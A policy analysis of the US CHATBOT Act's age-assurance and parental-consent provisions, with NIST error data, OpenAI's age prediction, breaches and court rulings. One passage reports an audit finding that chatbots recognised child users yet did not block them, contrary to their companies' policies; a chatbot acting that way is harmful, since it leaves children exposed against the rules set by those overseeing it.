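If the substitute did drop the "primary function" limit, the bill could also cover social networks with built-in assistants. Such a network may already hold a user's declared birth date, school and friends. It would have less need to ask for new proof of age, but a regulator would have more evidence from which to infer that the company knew the user's age.

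### People who use a chatbot without an account

The bill as introduced defines a "user" as someone who registers an account or creates a profile to access the chatbot. This leaves out people who use a chatbot in a browser without signing up.

Neither the consent rule nor the ban on targeted advertising would protect a signed-out 15-year-old, since the ban applies only to a "user". A signed-out 10-year-old who stated her age would still need a family account to continue, because section 3 covers any "individual" whom the company knows to be a child. In practice, the company would rarely know that a signed-out person was a child, because it might have only one short conversation to go on and no reliable way to connect it with the next.

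A chatbot service that offered no accounts might fall outside the bill entirely. A covered entity is a service that provides a chatbot "to users", and under the bill's definition, a service without accounts would have no users. Senators may not have intended this, and a court might resist a reading that left section 3 with no effect on those services.

Adults who did not want to prove their age could use a signed-out chatbot where one was available, which makes universal identification less likely than critics suggest. Minors could also use it, without a time limit, a conversation record or a parent's knowledge. A company worried about section 3 might end signed-out access, and adults would then lose their easiest way to use a chatbot anonymously.

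### CCIA's proposal to require actual knowledge

CCIA wants senators to remove implied knowledge from the definition of "know", so that a company would have duties only towards users whose age it actually knew. The sentence making this request is garbled and refers to "both bills" in a letter about three, but CCIA's aim is clear enough.

The change would remove most of the pressure to check ages. An ambiguous remark about homework would no longer create a risk for the company, and section 7(a)'s reasonable-person test would have little effect. Companies would still have duties towards users who gave an honest birth date or whose parents contacted the company.

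CCIA's proposal would also reward companies for not finding out how old their users are. The company in the opening example could leave the girl's messages unexamined and argue that it never knew her age, while a more careful competitor that detected young users would take on duties towards them. CCIA itself makes a similar complaint about the Kids Online Safety Act, warning that companies that gather age data for safety features increase their liability while those that avoid such investments escape it.

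California's consumer privacy law offers a compromise. It treats a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it. If the CHATBOT Act used that standard, a company could not simply ignore its own software's flag that the girl was probably a child, but it would have a much better defence than under the introduced bill if it had merely failed to notice her remark about turning 12.

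## How age checks work, how often they err and what they expose

A company that decided to check ages under the CHATBOT Act could ask for an identity document, estimate age from a face, predict it from behaviour, or rely on a signal from the user's device or app store. It would probably need several of these methods. *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), found that every existing method is either too inaccurate or unavailable to too many people. A workable system therefore has to let someone who fails one method try another.

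The bill also requires more than an over-18 check, because its rules for children and teens differ. A company has to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, and few people of either age carry proof of their age. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that for users under 18, a parent's consent or declaration will often be the most practical option. A chatbot company might ask the parent, whom it has to contact anyway, for the child's age.

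### Identity documents

The user photographs a passport, driving licence or other government document, and often takes a selfie so that software can compare the two faces. The images usually go to a specialist age-verification company. That company learns who the user is and which service they want to use, while the chatbot company learns only whether they are old enough. According to Rescorla and colleagues, however, nothing technical stops the two companies from matching a user's identity to their activity, and the user cannot find out whether they have done so.

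Document checks are accurate for people who have a document, but they exclude adults without one. They also do little to stop a teenager whose older brother completes the check for them. A company could prevent that only by checking the user's face again at each session, which would require collecting far more biometric data.

Section 7's limits on using and keeping voluntarily collected data would clearly cover these images, because the introduced bill does not require age checks. But a company that expects to defend its decisions to the FTC could argue that it must keep some proof to comply.

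### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation software estimates a user's age from a selfie alone. It doesn't need to identify the user or store the photograph. The best public evidence on its accuracy comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tests algorithms on photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

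For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs, the most accurate algorithm was wrong by 2.2 years on average and the least accurate by 5.9. Algorithms with errors that large cannot reliably tell 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds. Operators can compensate by setting a "challenge age", often 25, above the legal one. With a challenge age of 25, anyone who looks 25 or older gets through, and everyone else has to prove their age another way.

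The results for three of the algorithms show what that buffer costs:

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who pass | 18-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who pass | Adults aged 18 to 71 who need another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| Yoti (003) | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 9.2% |
| Viante (000) | 37.3% | 45.2% | 69.0% | 3.6% |

Idemia's algorithm stops 98 per cent of 17-year-olds, but it also stops 97 per cent of 18-year-olds and about 90 per cent of 20-year-olds. After a face check this strict, most young adults are asked for documents. Viante's algorithm lets nearly all adults through without that request, but it also lets through more than a third of 17-year-olds.

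Error rates also differ between groups. Hanaoka and colleagues, who use region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity, found that one Innovatrics algorithm estimated that 17 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa were 25 or older, compared with 2 per cent of boys from the same region and almost no boys born in Eastern Europe. Most of the algorithms made this mistake more often with girls. If a chatbot company used such an algorithm, some groups of girls would lose the bill's protections more often than other teenagers.

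Age estimation is improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that, by May 2026, the lowest rate of wrongly passing people at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7 per cent, and that gaps between groups were narrowing among the newest algorithms. Adults can still be treated unequally. An Onfido algorithm in the same round wrongly held back 6.0 per cent of women and 12.8 per cent of men, and both rates were among the best NIST had recorded.

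Results may well be worse in ordinary use. In the August 2025 tests, Yoti's newest algorithm had an average error of 3.3 years on office photographs of young adults and 4.3 years on border photographs, which officers take with a webcam. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom is probably more like the webcam picture. Estimates also vary between photographs of the same person. When NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 of the artist Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits, even the most consistent algorithm's errors had a standard deviation of about two years.

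That variation gives a 17-year-old a reason to try again with different glasses or a different expression. NIST did not measure repeated attempts, disguises or make-up. Rescorla and colleagues add that a user can bypass the camera and submit a forged video, which is easier on a desktop computer than on a phone.

### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI already predicts the ages of ChatGPT users. In September 2025 the company said it would "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, 2025). OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026.

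According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The company draws a new conclusion about the user from data it already holds, without asking them for more. That conclusion can override the birth date the user gave when signing up.

If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits sexual or violent role-play, among other things. The account stays open, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can ignore the prompt and stay in teen mode, or verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both.

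OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate, but never the images. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user verifies their age, so adults who dislike both must choose between continuing analysis of how they use ChatGPT and a single disclosure to Persona.

OpenAI calls the system "not perfect" and gives no error rate on its help page. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reported that a similar system at YouTube had wrongly flagged many adults. These reports show that mistakes happen but don't measure how often. Teens who are classified correctly may still be unprotected. In October, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026)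 reported a watchdog group's finding that some of the teen safeguards fail.

Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to ITIF. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s and identify them with its own age-prediction model and outside checks.

The independent audit *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) suggests that chatbots can already recognise many children. It covered 1,050 experiments run in December 2025 and January 2026. When messages explicitly indicated a user's age, the chatbots estimated it with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. When messages held only indirect clues, accuracy started at 19 per cent and rose to 42 per cent as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked the users they had identified as children, although their companies' own policies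 required it.

The audit tested what a chatbot can infer within a conversation, while systems like OpenAI's work at the account level. The audit is still relevant to the bill's implied-knowledge standard because it suggests that chatbots can already detect the clear signs of age a regulator would rely on.

Because OpenAI already predicts users' ages in the normal course of business, a regulator could argue under the CHATBOT Act that the company "knows" an account in teen mode belongs to a minor. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors now lose some features, but they could lose their accounts on the day the bill took effect unless they proved their age.

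The bill requires a parent's consent before a teen's account exists, but as Rescorla and colleagues note, a company cannot predict age from behaviour until there is some behaviour to analyse. OpenAI's age-prediction system also sorts people only into over and under 18, so it would not identify the under-13s who need a family account.

### How many adults would have to prove their age

Adults greatly outnumber minors on a general-purpose chatbot, so even a low error rate can affect a great many of them. Take an invented service with 100 million accounts, of which 95 million belong to adults and 5 million to minors. Its prediction system correctly flags 90 per cent of the minors, or 4.5 million. The number of adults it flags depends on its error rate:

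| Adults misclassified as minors | Adults asked for proof | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950,000 | 17% |
| 5% | 4.75 million | 51% |
| 10% | 9.5 million | 68% |

At a 5 per cent error rate, a user flagged as under age is slightly more likely to be an adult than a minor, even though the system correctly classifies 95 per cent of adults.

If the company skipped age prediction and asked everyone for a selfie, with a challenge age of 25, the NIST results imply that between 3.4 million and 13.7 million adults would need a further check. This estimate gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so the number would be higher for a chatbot with younger adult users.

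Combining the methods considerably reduces the number of documents collected. If the system flags 5 per cent of adults and 14 per cent of those fail a selfie check, about 665,000 people, or 0.7 per cent of the service's adults, would have to show a document. The real number would probably be higher, because adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers are likely to be young. Critics who predict that every adult would have to show identification are assuming the bluntest design a company could choose. But a layered system would still collect hundreds of thousands of documents, and it would analyse everyone's behaviour to decide whom to check.

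### What has leaked

EFF (2026) argues that personal information becomes vulnerable to leaks, theft and misuse as soon as a user hands it over for an age check. Its letter to the Senate Commerce Committee cites two incidents.

The larger known loss happened at Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had breached an outside company that handled its customer support and might have obtained photographs of government documents from about 70,000 users. Many of these users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age. Such appeals exist for people whom the ordinary age check gets wrong, so a chatbot company that misclassified millions of adults would need a large appeals process of the same kind.

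The other incident involved AU10TIX, an Israeli company that verifies identities for large online platforms. In June 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that an employee's login details, which gave access to a system containing names, birth dates and images of identity documents, had been circulating online for more than a year. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

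The two incidents show that outsourcing age checks moves the risk of a breach to a contractor without removing it. How often age checks lead to a breach is unknown, because nobody publishes the number of checks that end without one. The Reason Foundation adds that minors would be exposed too, since a system that verifies ages has to collect data from the children it protects.

### What better designs can hide

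Some supporters of age checks think the risk is worth taking. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In Senate testimony quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Child safety vs privacy* (2026), she asked for "proper age verification" to keep under-18s off chatbots and said it would save many lives. The CHATBOT Act does not impose such a ban, but any rule that treats minors differently depends on knowing which users are minors.

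Defenders also argue that a good system need not build up a store of documents. Prompt deletion is the simplest safeguard, because a thief cannot steal images the company has already deleted. But under Persona's seven-day limit, a busy service would always hold a week's worth of images. Users also cannot easily check that their images have been deleted. Discord's case suggests that documents are most likely to remain in appeals and support tickets, outside the automated process.

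Using a separate verifier keeps identity documents away from the chatbot company, which already holds the conversations, so a single breach would be less likely to expose both. But people also have to trust another company, often one they have never heard of.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof offers the strongest protection. An issuer, such as a state licensing agency, puts a digitally signed credential containing a user's birth date on the user's phone. When a chatbot service asks for proof of age, the phone computes a mathematical proof that the credential is genuine and that the birth date falls before the cut-off. The service can check the proof without seeing the name, the document or the birth date. In the systems that Rescorla and colleagues assess, neither the service nor the verifier learns who the user is.

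These systems are not yet widely used, and an adult without a suitable credential still needs another method. The proof also protects less privacy on a chatbot than on a site that people visit without an account. Someone who signs in with an email address and pays by card has already identified themselves to the company, so the benefit is that the company learns nothing more from the age check.

As introduced, the bill neither requires nor rewards the private designs. A company that wanted to limit its legal risk cheaply could choose whichever method its supplier offered.

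### Anonymity and the Supreme Court

Americans have a constitutional right to speak anonymously, which the Supreme Court upheld in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The law is less settled on whether adults may read, or ask a chatbot questions, without proving their age.

The Court answered part of that question on 27 June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, when it upheld a Texas law by six votes to three. The law requires a website to verify its visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned for the majority that states' power to keep such material from minors includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. He wrote that adults' right to see the material does not exempt them from an age check.

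On that view, the law burdens adults' speech only incidentally. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, a much harder test for a law to pass, because the law burdens adults' access to protected speech based on what that speech contains.

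The ruling is hard to apply to general chatbots because Thomas based his reasoning on speech that minors have no right to receive. Most of what a chatbot writes, such as help with an essay or a recipe, is lawful for a 15-year-old to read. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and rejected a general state power to decide which ideas children may encounter. The majority was also sceptical of laws requiring parental permission for minors to access speech. Thomas dissented, arguing that the freedom of speech does not include a right to address minors without going through their parents.

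The Texas test would also be hard to apply to chatbots. A court can ask what share of a pornography site's pages is sexual, but a chatbot writes each reply on request, so it has no stock of pages to measure. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, makes the broader point that chatbots do not fit easily into existing online safety rules for children. An age check limited to a chatbot's sexual features would be much closer to what the Court approved.

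The introduced bill does not order age checks, and its account rules apply regardless of a chatbot's output, so its sponsors could argue that it is content-neutral and should receive intermediate scrutiny. They could also point out that courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge hearing Garcia's lawsuit declined, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. But that argument would not remove users' own speech rights, since the questions they type are plainly speech.

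A Mississippi law is a closer comparison than the Texas one because it requires social networks to verify ages and obtain parents' consent for minors. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the state enforce it while a challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. If the CHATBOT Act led to universal age checks, it too could remain in force for years while judges doubted its validity.

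In comments reported by Common Dreams, Jenna Leventoff and Christopher Anders of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that some adults cannot verify their ages because they lack valid identification or digital skills, and that others might stay away for fear that a breach would expose what they had looked at. That fear may be stronger with chatbots, because people tell them about symptoms, debts and failing marriages in their own words.

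### Signals from a device or app store

Two of the CHATBOT Act's sponsors have proposed a design that could collect less information about each person. Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) with Schiff on 23 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill relies on an "age signal", which the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* defines as machine-readable information indicating whether a user has reached 18. A chatbot company could receive the signal from an operating system or app store and would not need the user's name, documents or birth date.

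The age signal reveals little, but section 3 of the SAFE KIDS Act would apply it to everyone. Chatbot companies would have to treat every user as a child until they had verified that the user was an adult. They would also have to use age-estimation technology and review accounts with it periodically. If two signals conflicted, the one indicating the younger age would prevail. The CHATBOT Act, by contrast, leaves age checks to a company's judgement. The SAFE KIDS Act also counts people without accounts as users, so adults could not avoid age checks by using a chatbot without signing in, as the CHATBOT Act would allow.

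A company that receives an age signal from a phone may still have to do the rest of this work. The bill lets the company rely on the signal if it has no conflicting information, but still requires the periodic review to use age estimation. The chatbot company could therefore analyse an adult's account even after they pass the check on their phone.

Under the bill, companies could use data from age checks only to estimate age, could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary and could not "share or sell" it. But the bill defines sharing as passing on personal information for a form of targeted advertising, so the ban might not cover an unpaid transfer for another purpose.

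In its August 2026 report, the think tank ITIF proposes that Congress require operating systems to offer a "trustworthy child flag". A parent could switch it on when setting up a device, or later in the settings. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block a child's access to that content. A user without a flag would count as an adult, so adults would not have to prove their age. ITIF opposes checking every user's age, and argues that the flag would not force chatbots to collect more personal information.

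The flag protects only children whose parents use it. If a parent never opens the settings, or the whole family shares one tablet, the child appears to be an adult. A child can also borrow or buy a device without the flag. Rescorla and colleagues note that device-based checks are fairly simple to deploy on phones, where most apps come through a controlled store, but much less practical on desktop computers. The flag also creates a privacy risk, because any site able to read it, including a malicious one, would learn that the visitor is a child.

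Both designs would also give more control to Apple and Google, which run the main mobile operating systems and app stores. If a store had to establish each user's age before sending a signal, it would need some evidence, so the identity check would move from the chatbot company to the store. Barrett criticized the app-store law for this arrangement. A flag that parents set avoids her objection to compulsory identification, because nobody has to prove anything to switch it on.

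Either signal could work alongside the CHATBOT Act as introduced. A company that received one would have strong evidence that a user was a minor, and less reason to check everyone else. But a signal that shows only whether a user is under 18 would not tell the company whether that user needed a family account or just a parent's consent. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as signed in October 2025, requires a more detailed signal. From January 2027, operating systems must send apps one of four age brackets, including one for under-13s. The brackets are based on the age the account holder enters when setting up the device, so the law requires no identity document, but the brackets are accurate only if the account holder answers honestly.

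## How an adult would prove to be the parent

A company that has determined that a user is 15 still does not know who her parents are. Section 4 of the introduced bill requires it to notify a parent directly and obtain that parent's verifiable consent before she can open an account. The text does not specify how the company should find the parent, or what would prove that the adult who replies is her parent.

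### One sign-up, step by step

Take Maya, a 15-year-old who enters her real birth date on a chatbot's sign-up page. Under the U.S. Senate's introduced text, her sign-up would probably go like this:

1. The company pauses the sign-up and asks Maya for a parent's email address or mobile number, because it has few other ways to get one.
2. It sends a notice to that address. The notice has to tell the parent only that Maya tried to create an account.
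3. The adult who opens the message goes through whatever proof the company asks for, and consents or refuses.
4. While asking for consent, the company also offers a family account, through which the adult could read Maya's conversations.
5. If the adult consents, the company opens Maya's account and records who agreed.

The company has to keep that record because section 4(b) lets the parent who consented revoke consent later, and the company must be able to recognise the same person months or years afterwards. An email address or a login might be enough, but some lasting link between parent and child has to exist even if the parent doesn't want a family account.

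Because Maya chooses the address in step 1, she could enter a second address of her own or her 19-year-old brother's. COPPA has the same weakness. The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, published online in the government's eCFR, lets a company collect a parent's contact details from the child solely to seek consent. The company must delete them if it doesn't get consent within a reasonable time. But COPPA covers only children under 13, so Maya's mother could not rely on that deletion duty.

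A COPPA notice also gives parents much more information. It has to state what data the company wants to collect, how the company would use it and who else might receive it. A company could send the same notice to the parents of teens, but section 4 does not clearly require it.

### What the FTC accepts as consent

The bill as introduced uses COPPA's definition of verifiable parental consent, so the FTC's rule is the best guide to what Maya's mother would have to do. The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Senators introduced the CHATBOT Act six days after that deadline.

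Any method has to be "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology" to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. The rule lists nine that qualify:

| Method | What the adult hands over | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form, sent by post, fax or scan | Name and signature | Someone signed the form |
| Card or online payment account | Card or account details | The person can use the account |
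| Phone call to trained staff | Voice and spoken answers | The caller convinced a staff member |
| Video call with trained staff | Face, voice and spoken answers | The caller looks like an adult |
| Government ID checked against a database | Driving licence, ID or Social Security number | The details match a real person |
| Knowledge-based questions | Identifying details and answers | The person knows facts about that identity |
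| Photo ID matched to a selfie | Images of the document and the face | The person is the one on the document |
| Email plus a follow-up step | Email address, sometimes a phone number or postal address | Someone controls the address |
| Text message plus a follow-up step | Mobile number, sometimes a postal address | Someone controls the phone |

Companies that use either form of government ID check must delete the parent's identification promptly afterwards. For the selfie method, trained staff must also confirm that the two faces match.

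Companies that use a payment card to verify a parent no longer have to charge it. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the notice explaining the agency's amendments, discusses evidence from an industry programme that oversees companies' compliance with COPPA. The programme reported that up to 11 per cent of parents chose the card method when they knew they would be refunded. The FTC expected more parents to use a card once companies stopped charging it.

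Email and text messages are the easiest methods, but only a company that does not disclose children's personal information to third parties may use them. Passing data to a contractor that helps run the service does not count as disclosure if the contractor uses it for nothing else. A chatbot company that kept minors' data within those limits could therefore get consent with two text messages, without asking for a passport. Companies can also ask the FTC to approve new methods.

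### Proof of adulthood and proof of parenthood

None of the nine methods requires evidence of a family relationship. A passport can show that a woman is 45 and a bank card that she has an account, but neither lists her children. A company that accepts a signed form is taking the signer's word. Staff on a video call can ask the woman about the child, but they may have nothing to check her answers against. Matching surnames or addresses would help a little, though many parents and children share neither.

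Birth certificates and court orders are better proof. But a company that collected them would hold more sensitive data than most critics of the bill have warned about, including a child's full name and place of birth. Loose checks protect that information but let through some adults who are not the child's parent.

Knowledge-based questions are also much easier for a teenager to beat than for a young child. The FTC requires them to be too hard for a child "age 12 or younger" in the parent's household. They usually rely on what the FTC calls "out-of-wallet" information, meaning facts that nobody could learn from the contents of the person's wallet. A 16-year-old may well know her mother's previous address or birthplace.

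Debit cards raise the same difficulty. The FTC acknowledged that more teenagers now have them, but kept the card method because it had seen no data showing that children under 13 do. That reasoning doesn't apply to Maya, who is a teenager. However, a card qualifies only if the payment system notifies the main account holder of each transaction, so if Maya used a card linked to her mother's account, her mother might at least find out afterwards.

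An adult wrongly accepted as a teen's parent could do more harm than approving an account. Suppose a teenager's controlling 20-year-old boyfriend persuades her to enter his email address as her parent's. If he passes the company's check, he can open a family account and read what she writes. COPPA requires a company to ensure that anyone asking to review a child's data is that child's parent. The bill as introduced has no separate check before an adult sees a teen's conversations, so the consent method would be the main barrier.

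### Reading section 4 closely

The Reason Foundation says the bill is vague about how to identify and verify parent-child relationships. It predicts that companies will use sensitive identifiers such as government documents or biometric data.

Its complaint about vagueness is fair, but its prediction is less convincing for proof of parenthood than for proof of age. Section 4(a)(4) treats a company as compliant if it makes the "reasonable efforts" that COPPA requires to notify a parent and obtain consent. If Maya's brother poses as her father and passes an accepted verification method, the company has probably done enough. A company that can satisfy the law with a text message therefore has little legal reason to demand a face scan from a parent. It has no such protection when it misjudges a user's age.

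Section 4(a)(4) is loosely worded, though. COPPA does not require any effort to reach the parent of a 15-year-old, because it defines a child as someone under 13. Taken literally, the clause might protect a company that complied with COPPA for users under 13 and never contacted a teenager's parent. The clause also applies to all of "this subsection", which includes the duties to offer a family account and to lock a teen's settings. A court would probably reject a reading that left section 4 with so little effect, and apply COPPA's standard to parents of teens instead. Senators could clarify this by adding a sentence to the bill.

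The protection does not clearly apply to section 3(b), which would require companies to close a known teen's existing account if no parent has consented. A company could write to every parent during the year before the law took effect and still have to close the account of each teen whose parent never answered. Reason's warning about broad account closures is therefore more persuasive than its warning about identity documents.

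Under section 4(c), companies need not ask for government-issued identification to verify the relationship or obtain consent, but the clause does not mention face scans or bank cards. It applies only to section 4, which covers teens. Section 3, which covers children under 13, has no matching clause, so a parent asked for a passport to set up a 10-year-old's family account could not cite section 4(c) in objecting. In practice the gap may be small, since COPPA already lets companies obtain consent for young children without an identity document.

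In his prepared remarks in August, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz did not explain how a parent would prove their relationship to the child, so the committee substitute may have changed either clause.

EFF also objects that every family with a teenager would have to go through the consent process, even though family accounts are optional for teens. That is nearly right, but the process would not apply to teens who use a chatbot without signing in, or to those whose age the company neither knows nor has good reason to know. Other families would probably have to repeat the process at each company, so the mother of a teenager who uses three chatbots might have to prove three times that she is the parent.

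Parents may find each request hard to complete. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a think tank that studies consent under COPPA, found that parents often don't know what verifiable parental consent is or why a company wants it. Children also tend to ask while a parent is cooking, driving or working. The Forum's earlier study, *The State of Play* (2021), also identified inconvenience as a problem, because some methods take more time or equipment than parents will put up with.

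### Families the process fits badly

The introduced bill's only definition of "parent" is that the term "includes a legal guardian". A company needs consent from one parent, and the text does not address what happens when two disagree.

If Maya's parents are divorced and her father consents, her mother may never hear about it. Section 4(b) gives the power to revoke consent to the parent who gave it, so her mother would have no clear right to close the account. Even if a court had given her mother sole authority over such decisions, the company would have no easy way of knowing. The company could let either parent revoke consent, but then Maya's parents might repeatedly open and close her account during a custody dispute.

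A grandmother who is raising her grandson without a court order is neither his parent nor his legal guardian. She could pass most of the FTC's methods, which mainly check that someone is an adult, but she would have to claim a status she lacks. When a child is in foster care, a state agency often has legal custody, though federal law lets foster carers make many everyday decisions about the child's social and extracurricular activities. The bill as introduced does not mention foster care, so a chatbot company would have to decide whether to accept a foster carer's consent or seek a caseworker's.

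Parents without identity documents or bank cards could use signed forms, phone calls, emails or texts, but the company chooses which methods to offer. When commenters objected to the selfie method, the FTC responded that parents who disliked it could tell companies so, and that it expected companies to take the feedback into account, but this gives parents no right to an alternative. Parents without legal status may be especially reluctant to send a document to a company they do not know.

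The bill could be hardest on a 17-year-old who has left home. It defines a teen by age alone, with no exception for emancipated minors, whom a court has released from parental control. If her parents refuse or ignore the message, she cannot have an account until she turns 18. The message might also put her at risk by alerting a parent whom she is avoiding. She could still use a chatbot without signing in, if the company allowed it, or use one of the teaching products the bill doesn't cover.

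### What happened under COPPA

Recent figures on how often minors fake a parent's consent are scarce, but older research found that many parents help their children get around age limits. danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed American parents for *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), when Facebook barred children under 13. More than half of the parents with a 12-year-old said the child had an account, and most of these parents had helped set it up.

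Those families gave false birth dates rather than forging consent. Facebook had an age limit but no consent process, so even a willing parent had to lie. The CHATBOT Act would improve on this by giving willing parents an honest route. But a parent who found the process tiresome could still tell a 15-year-old to enter an earlier birth year, and the company would then have neither consent nor an accurate age.

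Some companies might instead turn teens away, as many services did with children under COPPA. Large chatbot companies already have many teenage users and want to keep them, so they would probably build a consent process. A small company might find it cheaper to follow Anthropic and admit only adults. Parents would then be unable to let their teenagers use that company's product, even though the bill is meant to give them that choice.

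### From under-13s to 17-year-olds

EFF argues more broadly that Congress wrote COPPA for young children and should not extend its parental-consent requirement to people who may be months from voting age. The government does not require a parent's permission before a 17-year-old borrows a library book, looks something up on Wikipedia or types a question into Google. EFF sees no reason to require it when the teenager asks an AI assistant the same question.

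COPPA requires parental consent only for handling a child's data, so a 12-year-old can read a website that collects nothing about her without asking anyone. Under the introduced bill, she would need permission to open an account even with a company that would collect almost nothing.

When the FTC reviewed the COPPA rule in 2011, it considered covering teenagers but did not recommend it. It reasoned that teenagers are less likely than young children to provide a parent's real contact details and more likely to lie about their age. It also noted that minors' constitutional right to information grows as they get older. The practical concerns apply to Maya's sign-up, which depends on her giving her real birth date and her mother's real address.

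Supporters can respond that a law covering only children under 13 would miss the cases that brought parents to Congress. Garcia's son was 14 when he died, and Adam Raine was 16. The dangers the sponsors describe come from the conversation, and children are still vulnerable to them after turning 13.

That is a good reason to protect teenagers, but a weaker reason to require parental consent. Consent doesn't change what the chatbot writes. Its main benefits are that a parent learns the account exists and can refuse it. Any protection after a parent agrees would have to come from the locked settings, the family account or the substitute's new duties on suicide and obscene material.

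The bill as introduced also treats 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike. Senators could have required parental consent through age 15 and only a notice to parents of 16- and 17-year-olds. Some states have set the cutoff at 16 for social media.

### Parental consent in the courts

The Supreme Court's main discussion of laws that require parental permission for speech is in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case about violent video games. California's ban on sales to minors still let a parent, grandparent, aunt, uncle or guardian supply a game, and the state argued that the ban helped parents.

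Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, doubted that a state may punish businesses for conveying protected speech to children just in case their parents disapprove. In a footnote answering Thomas's dissent, he described such laws as imposing "governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". By the same logic, he wrote, a state could make it a crime to admit anyone under 18 to a political rally without a parent's written consent.

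Scalia also mocked California for not requiring anyone to verify that the adult was the child's parent or aunt. He took this as a sign that the state was not treating the problem seriously. A challenger could therefore call the CHATBOT Act ineffective if its checks on parenthood were loose, but strict checks would add to the burden on families and on speech.

*Brown* does not settle the matter. The Court applied strict scrutiny in that case because California had singled out games for their violent content, whereas Section 4 of the introduced bill applies whether a conversation is about algebra or suicide. Opponents can also cite *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), quoted in EFF's letter, in which the Court recognised that minors have "a significant measure of First Amendment protection".

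Between April and June 2025, federal trial judges blocked laws in Ohio, Florida and Georgia that require parental consent for social media accounts. Appeals courts then sided with all three states.

On 18 June 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Ohio could enforce its parental consent rule for under-16s (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Federal appeals court rules Ohio can require parental consent for children*). The court found that the law "precisely targets" the problem Ohio wanted to address (Cortright, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Overturns Block on Ohio's Parental Consent Law*). On the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) criticises the judges for opening with selected horror stories about social media and ignoring evidence that its effects on children are more mixed.

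In October the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia and Florida, lifted the block on Georgia's law. That law, described in MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026), is stricter than the CHATBOT Act because it requires platforms to verify every user's age as well as get a parent's permission for users under 16. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reported that the same court also reversed an order that had kept Florida from enforcing its limits on children's accounts.

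Tennessee's law is closer to the CHATBOT Act in age range because it requires consent for everyone under 18. In late August 2026, a federal appeals court revived an attempt by NetChoice, a technology industry group, to block the law, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). The court did not rule that the law was invalid.

App-store laws met more resistance at first. In December 2025, a federal trial judge in Texas blocked the state's version shortly before it was due to take effect. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could come in or buy a book. His ruling was preliminary and predates the decisions on Ohio, Georgia and Florida. The CHATBOT Act is also narrower, because it would regulate one kind of product, while an app store controls access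 to almost every kind.

The appeals rulings make the CHATBOT Act easier to defend than it would have been in 2025. But they bind only courts in their own regions, and they concern social media. To rely on them, the bill's supporters would need to persuade a judge that a chatbot account is more like a social media account than like a library book or a video game.

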